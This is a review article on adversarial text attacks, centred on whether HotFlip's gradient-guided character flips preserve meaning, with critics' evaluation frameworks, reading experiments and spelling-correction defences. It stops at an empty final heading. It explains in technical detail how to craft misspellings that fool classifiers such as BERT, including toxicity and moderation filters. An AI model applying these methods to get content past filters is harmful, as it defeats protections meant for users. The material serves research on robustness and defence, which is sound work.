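# Whether HotFlip's character flips preserve meaning

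## What HotFlip does and why its authors say meaning survives

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Most early research dealt with images, where an attacker can shift many pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. Text consists of separate symbols, so the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol, which a reader may notice. Work on text therefore tends to make a weaker claim, that a reader will still understand the sentence even if they notice the edit.

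HotFlip finds such edits one character at a time. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *HotFlip*, mainly as a way to fool text classifiers, and presented it at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker uses the model's own parameters and gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the model's answers. Its basic edit, the character flip, replaces one character with another. The authors say that after a few such changes a reader will very likely find the meaning preserved or be able to infer it, and they cite Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis on letter position in word recognition.

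Whether HotFlip's authors are right depends on which of three properties we check. A change is perceptible if a reader can see that someone has altered the text. It preserves the label if people would still put the text in the same class, such as "sports" or "positive". It preserves meaning if the text still says the same thing as the original, which is a stricter requirement. If an editor changes the score in a match report from 3–1 to 2–1, nobody who reads only the new version can see the change, and the report is still about sport, but it now says something false. In a report of a "footbsll match", the typo is obvious but the meaning is intact.

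### How the search finds a flip

HotFlip's main target was a neural network that reads news items character by character and sorts them into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The items came from AG's News, a standard collection with 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for every character in the alphabet. The list has a 1 in the place of the character it represents and 0 everywhere else. Flipping "a" to "b" means subtracting 1 in the "a" place and adding 1 in the "b" place.

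The attacker wants to raise the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Trying every flip and measuring the loss each time would work but takes long. HotFlip uses the gradient instead, which gives, for every place in every vector, the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry grew slightly. For the *j*-th character of the *i*-th word, the estimated effect of flipping *a* to *b* is a difference of two gradient entries:

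$$\text{estimated rise in loss} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

Here *J* is the loss and *x* is the input. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the entries, for every position and every possible replacement. HotFlip then subtracts and picks the largest difference.

The paper's first example is a sentence about the South African township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimisim" (the misspelling of "optimism" is in the unaltered text). The classifier labelled it World with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the classifier labelled it Science/Technology with 95% confidence. The gradients below are invented to show the arithmetic for the last letter of "mood". The entry for "d" is −0.4.

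| Replacement | New string | Invented gradient | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | moon | 1.9 | 1.9 − (−0.4) = 2.3 |
| P | mooP | 1.7 | 1.7 − (−0.4) = 2.1 |
| x | moox | 0.2 | 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6 |

On these numbers, "moon" would raise the loss most, but HotFlip bars flips that produce a word in its vocabulary, so the search chooses "mooP" instead. The published confidences imply that the loss actually rises by at least 2.4. The probability of World falls from 57% (a log-loss of about 0.56) to at most 5% (a log-loss of at least 3.0).

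Few typos have this effect. Ebrahimi's doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), shows another flip in the same sentence, "township" to "townshiq", which leaves the label at World with 52% confidence. Human readers would find the two typos about equally harmful. Making the same number of changes as HotFlip, but at random, fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time.

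When one flip is not enough, HotFlip runs a beam search. It keeps the most promising partly altered texts (ten of them, for classification), computes new gradients for each, adds the next flip, and stops when the classifier errs or the budget runs out. Because the gradient only estimates the effect of a flip, HotFlip damages texts somewhat more than it has to. On a sample of 100 short texts, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with a slower beam search that measured the true loss of every candidate. The slower search needed only a single change for 59% of the texts, compared with 34% for the gradient search, which made about one extra flip on average. The gradient search found its single-change examples in 0.11 seconds instead of 10.3. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) saw the same trade-off when they attacked a detector of toxic comments. A variant that checked more candidates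 against the model itself needed 3.2 flips on average, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary search with a beam of ten.

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the fourth character flips from "t" to "!", and the blank after it flips to "t". To turn "ships" into "hips", the remaining letters move one place to the left and the last position becomes blank, so all five positions change for the network, although a reader sees only one missing letter. The estimate for such an edit adds up the gradient differences and scales the total for the number of flips. Ebrahimi reports that on news texts of up to 25 words, flips alone overturned 99.39% of the classifier's correct classifications, compared with 82.92% for insertions and 79.26% for deletions.

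### The limits on the search

Ebrahimi and colleagues said the vocabulary rule was meant to avoid changes "more likely to change the meaning of text". They also limited changes to 10% of a document's characters and to one per word. The one-per-word limit helps readers, though they said they chose it to make the search faster.

Within these limits the attack succeeded on more than 90% of texts, even counting only errors the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. It changed 4.1% of the characters on average at a confidence threshold of 50%, and 5.28% at 90%. Each change falls in a different word, so if a word and the space after it take up about six characters, changing 4.1% of characters alters roughly one word in four, and the full 10% budget would alter more than half. The Soweto sentence, with one change in 99 characters, has a much lower rate of changes than average. Only 30% of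 the adversarial examples had one or two changes.

The dissertation includes a page of the other examples. One Business item concerns a "BeleaguereB Russian e.ergy gidnt" facing a "ruindus bax bi.l". Most readers will understand it with some effort, but everyone will notice the changes. Yet a 2023 course handout, the University of Idaho's *Lecture 14 Adversarial Examples in Text and Audio*, describes the attack as leaving meaning unchanged and as "often unnoticed by human readers". Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test whether readers notice the changes, but their examples strongly suggest that readers would.

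### The human study

The authors tested whether people could still name a text's topic after the flips. They drew 600 items at random from AG's News, 150 from each of the four classes, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They altered half of them with HotFlip, and all 300 then fooled the classifier. At least three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points.

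At least one of the three workers chose the right topic for 98.3% of clean items and 98% of altered ones. That is a lenient test, since three people guessing at random among four topics would pass it 58% of the time. All three workers were right 7.95 points less often on altered texts than on clean ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this gap to the fall in median accuracy, which makes a unanimous correct answer less likely. That explains perhaps half of it. If three workers err independently, each at the median rate, the chance that all are right falls by 4 points, from 67% to 63%. The rest could be noise, because the standard error of such a gap is close to 4 points with 300 items on each side. The flips could also have made a minority of texts much harder while barely affecting most, which would not show up in the median.

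The study is therefore fairly good evidence on label preservation. The classifier had mislabeled every altered text, yet people sorted these texts almost as well as they sorted unaltered news. Gil and colleagues found much the same for toxicity. They trained a network to imitate HotFlip's choices, used it to alter toxic comments, and had five annotators judge each of 150 sentences, a mix of toxic, non-toxic and altered ones. Annotators called 89.8% of the original toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones.

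In the poster version of *HotFlip*, however, Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues state that the altered texts are much more likely to preserve meaning than to alter it, and they use the two accuracy figures to make that finding concrete. The dissertation makes the stronger claim that the examples "rarely alter the meaning of a sentence". But no worker in this study saw an original next to its altered version or was asked whether the two meant the same thing. (The researchers did show workers such pairs when they tested a word-level version of HotFlip.) A topic is a coarse property of a news item, and dozens of words point to it, so it can survive the loss of any one of them.

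In one of the dissertation's Sports examples, the baseball player Lance Berkman will "unvergo arthrosoopic surgery within the next \0 days". "Unvergo" and "arthrosoopic" are easy to repair, but a backslash has replaced the first digit of the number, so the reader cannot tell whether the operation will happen within ten days or thirty. Anyone would still file the item under Sports. A typo in an ordinary word leaves enough letters to reconstruct it, while a digit carries information that the rest of the sentence does not repeat.

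Ebrahimi also examined the errors. No worker correctly labelled four of the altered items (the 98% figure would imply six), and for each of the four, all the workers picked the same wrong topic. Ebrahimi attributes most of the workers' mistakes to ambiguity in the news items themselves. Two of the four were international stories that could as well have been labelled World, and one was a technology story containing the word "game", which led workers to choose Sports. In the fourth, about odd things for sale on eBay, the flips turned "PC museum" into "P\museul", destroying the one phrase the label depended on, and workers chose Business instead of Science/Technology. Ebrahimi concedes that this change hid enough information to mislead a reader, and that without it at least one worker would very likely have been right.

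### Flips that make other words

The vocabulary rule should stop a flip from turning one word into another, but the paper's list of single-word examples suggests that it does so only in part. The list is meant to show how far one edit can move a word inside the network. After "local" becomes "loral", its nearest neighbours are words like "moral" and "coral", and "local" itself is not among the top five. Some entries also look confusing for a human reader. A flip turns "Alps" into "llps", and deletions turn "lowered" into "owered" and "ships" into "hips". All three edits affect the first letter.

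"Hips" is an ordinary English word. A check of this kind catches only the words on its list, so if the rule applied to "hips", the vocabulary must have lacked it. Whether a reader would recognize it as "ships" depends on the sentence. A reader would understand "The navy sent three hips to the Gulf", but might misread "the hips were badly damaged". The paper prints these words without their sentences, so the examples don't show how often a reader would go wrong. In the dissertation, Ebrahimi calls the deletions on the list "more benign" because they often keep a word's prefix or tense, but that remark is about how the network represents the word internally. "Actr" does keep the beginning of "actor", but "hips" and "owered" have lost the beginnings of their original words.

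The dissertation's examples of HotFlip attacking a German-to-English translation system include a clearer failure. The original sentence quotes a spokesman "in Kiew", the German name for Kyiv, but the altered version places him "in Kiel", a port in northern Germany. Other words in the altered sentence contain visible typos, but "Kiel" doesn't look like one, so a German reader has no particular reason to doubt it. Another example changes "3000" demonstrators to "s000". The human study covered only English news topics, so it included neither sentence.

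### What the authors said about translation

Meaning matters more in translation than in classification because the correct output depends on nearly every word. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) extended HotFlip to translation. The paper, which later critics of text attacks singled out, opens with a mistake by Facebook's translation system. The system confused an Arabic word with another that differed by one character and translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

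This paper also uses the vocabulary rule but justifies it differently. If a flip turns German "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), the authors note, nobody should be surprised to find "nude" in the translation. The system would have translated its input correctly, so the attack would have exposed no fault. This comes close to admitting that a one-letter flip can change the meaning outright, and that the word list is what prevents this.

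The attacks varied widely in severity. Some only had to remove a chosen word from the translation, and the successful ones took between 1.5 and 1.9 character changes on average, depending on the language. Others had to replace the chosen word with a particular new one. These could change up to 20% of the characters and were no longer limited to one change per word. To make the system write "psychopath" for "therapist", the search turned "Psychotherapeut" into "Psy6hothearpeiut", which a German reader can probably still decipher. To replace "competition" with "throwaway", it turned "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could recover the word from that string or from the rest of the sentence, in which war is no longer a [missing word] between states. It is doubtful that this meets the definition of an adversarial example at the start of this section, since the altered sentence no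 longer has the same correct translation as the original.

The paper reports no test with human readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues list "better characterizing which character changes affect intelligibility the least" among their next steps, so they treated the question as open. In the longer 2017 text of HotFlip, they had already written, when discussing training on altered texts, that both character-level and word-level adversarial examples "could render the text incoherent or change the meaning", and that limits such as a cap on the number of flips can control how severe this is.

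## How critics define and measure preserved meaning

HotFlip left open which character changes least affect readers' understanding. Critics of text attacks began with the more basic objection that readers can see these changes, whereas small changes to an image can go unseen. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a reader will generally notice even one changed character. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, cite HotFlip in writing that changes to text "are all perceptible", and say this raises questions about what should count as an adversarial example. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, agree that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable".

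These critics are right about HotFlip, which on average puts a typo in about every fourth word. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, classes it among attacks whose edits a fast reader may miss. That is plausible for a single flip in a long sentence, but not for a typical example. The general claim about text has an exception, because some characters, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a", look the same on screen but have different codes. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, mentions later attacks that exploit encodings, but HotFlip's published flips are all visible.

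Invisibility mattered for images because two pictures that nobody can tell apart must show the same thing, so the right answer cannot have changed. A visible edit to text gives no such guarantee, so researchers have to establish in some other way that the meaning is the same. Michel and Morris, with their colleagues, accept this and require edits to preserve meaning rather than be invisible. Other papers, including *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), still call imperceptibility necessary but enforce it through proxies such as the number of edits or a score for semantic change.

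### Letting the attacker's purpose decide

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that misspellings can hardly threaten a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words. It concludes that researchers should use misspellings only to make models more robust. But spammers, as Pruthi and colleagues note, have long misspelled words to get past filters while keeping their messages readable.

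Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, build on cases like this. Someone sending an insult through a moderation filter needs the filter to miss it and the target to understand it, but loses nothing if the target notices an odd spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the attacker's meaning and needing few queries above small edits and fluent text, although they grant that spam and fake news work better when they look natural.

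The researchers also had people judge whether altered texts kept the attacker's meaning, with 2 as the highest score. The six attacks targeted BERT, a widely used language model, and had access only to its decisions. DeepWordBug misspells words. ROCKET, the researchers' own attack, inserts spaces, changes characters and adds harmless words. The other four replace whole words.

| Attack | Kind of edit | Disinformation | Toxic text |
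|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | Characters | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | Characters | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | Characters and added words | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| TextFooler | Words | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| SememePSO | Words | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| PWWS | Words | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The attacks that misspell words scored above all the word-replacement attacks on both tasks, which is direct human evidence that misspellings tend to preserve meaning. But on toxic text the stronger DeepWordBug setting scored only 1.03, barely ahead of PWWS, so heavier misspelling can remove a good deal of meaning. The meaning of a toxic comment often depends on one or two words, and an attack is most likely to garble those words.

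HotFlip was not in this comparison, and the argument from the attacker's purpose applies to it only partly. Chen and colleagues object that real attackers cannot see a model's gradients, which HotFlip needs. They think white-box access makes sense when developers are testing or improving their own model, but they say edits should still be small when the goal is to produce extra training data. Researchers who attack detectors also still measure quality. For example, *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses Chen and colleagues' datasets but reports sentence similarity, fluency and added grammatical errors.

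### Meaning kept in the source, lost in the translation

Michel and colleagues studied machine translation, where a change in the input can rightly change the output. For example, a good system should produce a different translation if someone edits "he's very friendly" to "he's very adversarial". They argue that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source text but destroy the meaning of the translation. They criticize earlier attacks on translation, including the translation version of HotFlip, for measuring only the damage to the output.

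Their framework scores both sides. Let *x* be the original sentence and *x̂* the altered one. Source similarity, *s_src*, compares *x* with *x̂*. Target similarity compares a system translation with a human reference translation. Call it *b* for the system's translation of the original sentence and *a* for its translation of the altered one. The damage to the translation is the relative fall from *b* to *a*:

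$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{b - a}{b}\right)$$

If the translation scored 0.60 before the attack and 0.45 after it, the relative fall is 0.25. Using a relative fall keeps language pairs comparable when one is easier to translate than another. The attack's success is the sum of the two scores:

$$S = s_{src}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{tgt}$$

An attack succeeds if the sum of source similarity and translation damage exceeds 1, meaning the translation lost a larger share of its score than the source did. An unchanged sentence scores exactly 1 (full similarity, no damage), so it doesn't count as a success.

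The framework can take human ratings or an automatic score as its measure of similarity. For human raters, Michel and colleagues wrote a six-level scale:

| Rating | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different meaning, or one sentence is meaningless |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning |
| 2 | Some key information differs |
| 3 | Same key information, different details |
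| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, some unnatural expressions |
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, both sentences well formed |

A readable typo would presumably score a 4 on this scale. HotFlip's own human study can't be used to distinguish a 4 from a 1, because participants identified only the topic of a news item.

To find an automatic substitute for human ratings, the researchers had people rate 900 French sentence pairs, 300 from each of three attacks. Equal numbers of pairs had one, two and three altered words. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The ratings correlated best with chrF (0.586), which counts the short character sequences that two texts share and gives extra weight to how much of the original is kept. The correlation was lower for METEOR (0.440), which also matches synonyms and word stems, and for BLEU (0.415), which counts shared word sequences.

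All three attacks used gradients to choose replacements, much as HotFlip does, but they replaced whole words in the system's input. The unconstrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary, while the nearest-neighbour attack could use only the ten words whose vectors were closest to the original word's. The internal-swap attack swapped neighbouring letters inside a word and had to produce a string outside the vocabulary. If no swap did, it repeated the last letter. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced the first word with "construisant" (building), the nearest-neighbour attack with "interrogez" (interrogate), and the swap attack with "Puorquoi".

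The main comparison used three edits per sentence in twelve settings, which combined three language pairs (French, German and Czech into English), two network designs, and two types of vocabulary (whole words and word pieces). The first three columns of figures below are for French into English with a word-based LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. The last column gives the lowest and highest sums across all twelve settings.

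| Edit | Source similarity | Target decrease | Success | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal swap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 | 1.03–1.10 |
| Unconstrained word replacement | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour word | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.98 |

Before rounding, the unconstrained attack's sum is 0.999, just short of the threshold. Only internal character swaps passed it consistently. Their advantage came entirely from preserving the source better, since unconstrained replacement did more damage to the translation in all twelve settings. The failures that Michel and colleagues measured therefore came from replacing words, not from the one kind of misspelling they tested.

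### How much of this carries over to HotFlip

The result depends partly on the choice of chrF, which compares character sequences. Swapping two letters leaves most of a word's sequences intact, while a different word of the same length may share none. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this. When they measured source similarity with METEOR instead, nearest-neighbour words scored higher than swaps for Czech and German, though not for French. They defend chrF because it matched human ratings better than METEOR did, even for nearest-neighbour words, but the margin for those words was small (0.606 against 0.584).

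For swaps, chrF's correlation with the ratings was only 0.383, the weakest of the three attacks, so it explains about 15% of the variation. The correlation could be low because raters gave nearly every swap a 4, which would leave little variation to explain. The average rating for each attack would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the correlations. It does report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. Swaps averaged above 0.78 in every setting, but we can't tell from the 90% figure how many pairs above 0.78 had kept their meaning.

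On single sentences, the scores can understate both how well the source keeps its meaning and how much the translation loses. "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" is easy to read as "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("It was in July 1969"), but its source chrF is only 0.54 because two typos affect much of a short sentence. The system's new translation, "This is. in 1969", omits the month, but the target decrease is zero because the wording happens to overlap with the reference.

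For character flips, the more serious problem is that chrF doesn't account for which letter changed. In a sentence of 50 letters, one flip near the middle lowers chrF from 1 to about 0.92. The score would be almost the same whether "Kiew" became "Kiex", which a German reader could correct, or "Kiel", which is another city.

An internal swap also changes a word much less than a HotFlip flip does. It keeps every letter and leaves the first and last in place. HotFlip can replace any character, including a first letter or a digit, with any other, so the original character is lost. Michel and colleagues' result is decent evidence that mild misspellings can damage a model's output more than they damage the input, but showing the same for HotFlip would require a separate test.

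For classifiers, they suggest counting the target damage as 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 otherwise, and adjusting the threshold. If the threshold stayed at 1, practically every attack that changed the label would pass, however garbled the text. They propose no new value, so their framework doesn't directly settle whether HotFlip's news examples preserve meaning.

### Why meaning matters in training

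Developers often train a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Each altered sentence keeps its original answer, so if the edit changed the meaning, the model learns a wrong answer. Michel and colleagues tested this by training the word-based LSTM only on altered sentences. With unconstrained word replacement, translation quality on clean text fell by 2.3 to 3.2 chrF points (out of 100), depending on the language. With internal swaps, it fell by less than half a point. When half the training weight stayed on unaltered sentences, the harm from unconstrained replacement largely disappeared.

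Training only on swaps also reduced the damage from later swap attacks, for French from 23.6% to 15.7%. Training on unconstrained replacements slightly increased it, to 25.7%. Training on edits that ignored meaning therefore lowered accuracy without protecting against misspellings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had run a similar experiment with HotFlip. They flipped as many as 20% of the characters in each training text, well above the attack's usual limit. Training on these texts lowered the classifier's error on clean news from 8.27% to 7.65% and the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. If the flips had often changed a text's correct topic, the error on clean news would more likely have risen. The result supports the claim that the flips preserve the topic label, but not the stricter claim that they preserve meaning.

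### Four constraints instead of one

Morris and colleagues define a successful adversarial example as one that fools the model and meets a set of constraints, which vary with the use. They illustrate the four kinds of constraint with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
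| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | The texts differ in few characters | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | The text shows no sign of alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Keeping changes unnoticeable is one constraint among several, and only some attackers have to meet it. A plagiarist trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but someone distributing an illegal PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know about the alterations and don't mind.

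Morris and colleagues would show raters the original and altered texts and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An attack would need an average of at least 4 to pass. They advise against asking how "similar" the texts are, since people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. To test whether the changes arouse suspicion, they would mix real and altered texts and ask people to pick out the altered ones.

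The critics favour sentence-encoder similarity over chrF as an automatic measure because it agrees better with human judgment. But it also makes mistakes. Morris found that one encoder gave "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" a similarity of 0.93. Morris thinks attacks like HotFlip avoid this problem because they usually limit the number of edits instead of relying on a model's judgment. That is true if the aim is to keep the text looking the same, but an edit limit is just as unreliable as a check on meaning, since "Kiew" and "Kiel" are different cities whose names are one edit apart.

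### What readers must be able to correct

Morris and colleagues list character substitution, citing HotFlip, as intended to meet every constraint except grammaticality, but they ran their own tests only on synonym substitution. They say that a few misspellings may not raise suspicion, and that meaning survives "as long as human readers can correct the misspellings". *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a benchmark of low-level text attacks, likewise requires that ordinary people can still decipher the text.

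HotFlip probably fails on suspicion. Typists do make mistakes, but they seldom put one in every fourth word, and they rarely end a word with a stray capital, as in "mooP". The condition on meaning is more demanding than it sounds, because a reader has to notice that a word is wrong and then recover the right one. HotFlip's published examples differ on both points:

| Altered text | Does the error show? | Can a reader restore the original? |
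|---|---|---|
| "in a mooP of optimism" | Yes | Yes, from the phrase |
| "the oBposition Conservatives" | Yes | Yes, from the word alone |
| "loral" for "local" | Yes | Usually, but "moral" and "coral" also fit the letters |
| "hips" for "ships" | Only if the sentence makes no sense | Yes, once the reader suspects an error |
| "the next \0 days" | Yes | No |
| "in Kiel" for "in Kiew" | No | No |

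The first two rows come from the examples at the start of Ebrahimi and colleagues' paper, and both easily meet the condition. The last two fail it, one because readers can see that a digit is missing but cannot restore it, and the other because they have no reason to doubt "Kiel".

For character flips, non-suspicion can therefore conflict with preserved meaning. A flip that produces another real word is the least suspicious kind and the most likely to mislead, because readers may not notice that something needs correcting, as they would with an obvious typo. HotFlip's ban on flips that produce vocabulary words protects meaning partly by keeping the errors visible.

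## Misspellings, human readers and spelling correction

How easily readers can correct a misspelled word depends on how its letters were changed and where in the word the change was made. The best-known finding, which HotFlip cites, is about reordered letters. HotFlip replaces letters instead, which makes words harder to read than reordering does.

### Swapped letters and replaced letters

*The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (Rawlinson, 1976) reports some 36 small experiments with adults and children. In some, Rawlinson kept the first two and last two letters of each word and shuffled the rest. In others, Rawlinson replaced the original letters with x's. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely without regard to their position, so they can recognize a word from enough of its letters, even out of order.

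Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, quotes a 1999 letter in which Rawlinson says that shuffling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page. This anecdote about one person suggests that the critics' rule that readers notice even one changed character is too strong for swaps of middle letters.

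In 2003 an anonymous text spread online claiming that people can read a word as long as its first and last letters stay in place. Davis shows this is wrong by jumbling three news sentences according to the rule. Most people can read "A vheclie epxledod", but "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient) takes real effort. Some jumbled sentences can be unscrambled in more than one way. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or shapers with points and pleats.

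Davis thinks jumbled text is easiest to read when the swapped letters are next to each other ("porbelm" rather than "pborlem"), when the result is not another word (as when "salt" becomes "slat"), and when the context makes the word predictable. Davis cites a 1981 paper by McCusker, Gough and Bias for the special role of outer letters. When people see a word very briefly, they detect its outer letters more easily than its middle ones, and when they misplace middle letters, they tend to swap them.

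Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much swapped letters slow reading. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had swapped letters. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 with swaps inside words, 189 with swaps at the ends and 163 with swaps at the beginnings. They answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words.

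The paper also summarizes a 1975 experiment in which Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters. The table converts both sets of results into reading time, with normal text as 1. The examples are all versions of "problem".

| Place in the word | Neighbours swapped | Similar-looking letters put in | Dissimilar letters put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 1.12 (probelm) | 2 (pncblem) | 3 (prkylem) |
| End | 1.35 (problme) | 2 (problnc) | 3 (problky) |
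| Beginning | 1.56 (rpoblem) | 2.5 (qroblem) | 4 (fyoblem) |

Replaced letters cost far more time than swapped ones wherever they fall. They also reduced comprehension in every case except similar-looking letters inside the word. Later work agrees on the direction. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, call it a robust finding in adults that a preview of "markey" disrupts recognition of "monkey" more than a preview of "mnokey" does. (A preview is what readers glimpse before their eyes reach the word.)

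These results support HotFlip less than its citation of Rawlinson suggests, because HotFlip replaces letters, even first letters, without regard to whether the replacement looks similar. But most of the 1975 examples replace two letters in a word and HotFlip replaces only one, so its flips probably slow readers less than the table implies. Neither experiment covers flipped digits.

### A model that restores words

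Pruthi and colleagues used the findings on jumbled letters to design their attack. It can swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. To keep the text readable, it edits only the inside of a word and skips stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words of fewer than four letters. For a one-edit attack, it tries every permitted edit until the classifier makes a mistake. For two edits, it keeps the most damaging first edit and searches again.

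The main target was a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One well-chosen edit cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing. BERT dates from 2018, and these figures describe models of that period.

As a defence, Pruthi and colleagues put a word recognition model in front of the classifier. The model is a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. It receives each word as a first letter, a last letter, and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" are identical to it and swapping internal letters has no effect. For other edits, it has to use context. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews that they had deliberately misspelled.

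The model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for words outside it. The first passes the unknown string on unchanged. The second replaces it with "a", which carries almost no information about sentiment. The third passes it to a background model with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.

The table gives BERT's accuracy against attacks that could use any of the four kinds of edit. "Words wrong" is the share of words the corrector got wrong in a separate test, in which a program misspelled every word the rules allowed.

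| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits | Words wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% | – | – |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% | – |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 30.3% |
| Word recognition, background model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
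| Word recognition, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

Training on adversarial examples barely helped, because the classifier learned the altered words it saw but did not generalize to new ones.

The most accurate corrector was not the most robust defence. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the share of distinct outputs that an attacker can induce. Take a sentence *s*, misspell one of its words in all *n* permitted ways, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier after correction:

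$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct corrected inputs}}{n}\right]$$

If 100 misspellings produce 11 different inputs to the classifier, the sensitivity is 11%. Each distinct input gives the attacker another chance to cause an error. When the corrector replaces every unrecognized string with "a", it removes most of those chances, even though it hasn't recovered the original words.

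Keyboard edits are the most similar to HotFlip's character flips because they also replace a letter, though only with a neighbouring key and only inside the word. A single keyboard edit cut BERT's accuracy to 54.3%, and the "a" fallback raised it to 78.8%. The same defence completely restored accuracy against internal swaps, from 64.1% to 88.3%.

### What correction implies about meaning

A working spelling corrector makes character attacks less dangerous. If a moderation service can restore misspelled insults before classifying them, the attacker gains little. But the correction has no bearing on whether the misspelled insults kept their meaning.

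Successful correction is some evidence that the meaning survived. A spelling corrector can restore "downbeat" from "dwnbeat" only if the remaining letters and the context still indicate that word, and a human reader has the same information and knows more about language. With the background model, the corrector got about 93% of words right. That figure seems to include words the corrector left unchanged, so the share of misspelled words it recovered was probably lower.

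The headline accuracy of 75.0% is weaker evidence of recovery, because the "a" fallback deletes the words it cannot identify. The figure shows label preservation, meaning that a review's sentiment often survives the loss of a word. In a second test, on paraphrase detection, the fallback lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelled names.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested human readers, who identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews that the classifier had got wrong, and in 49 of 50 unchanged ones. The one-review difference is well within chance. However, the check was small and, like HotFlip's human study, had readers judge the label. The attack also made only one or two edits per review, far fewer than a typical HotFlip attack.

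Even these limits don't rule out every change of meaning. In a later test of Pruthi and colleagues' attack, dropping the "k" from "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" gave "Everyone really lies the newest benefits", and replacing one letter turned "seeing someone beat him" into "sewing someone beat him". Both edits follow the limits, since they change internal letters in words that are long enough, but unlike HotFlip, the attack has no rule against producing other words. A reader would probably suspect a typo in both, because the sentences no longer make sense.

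### Giving up on the exact word

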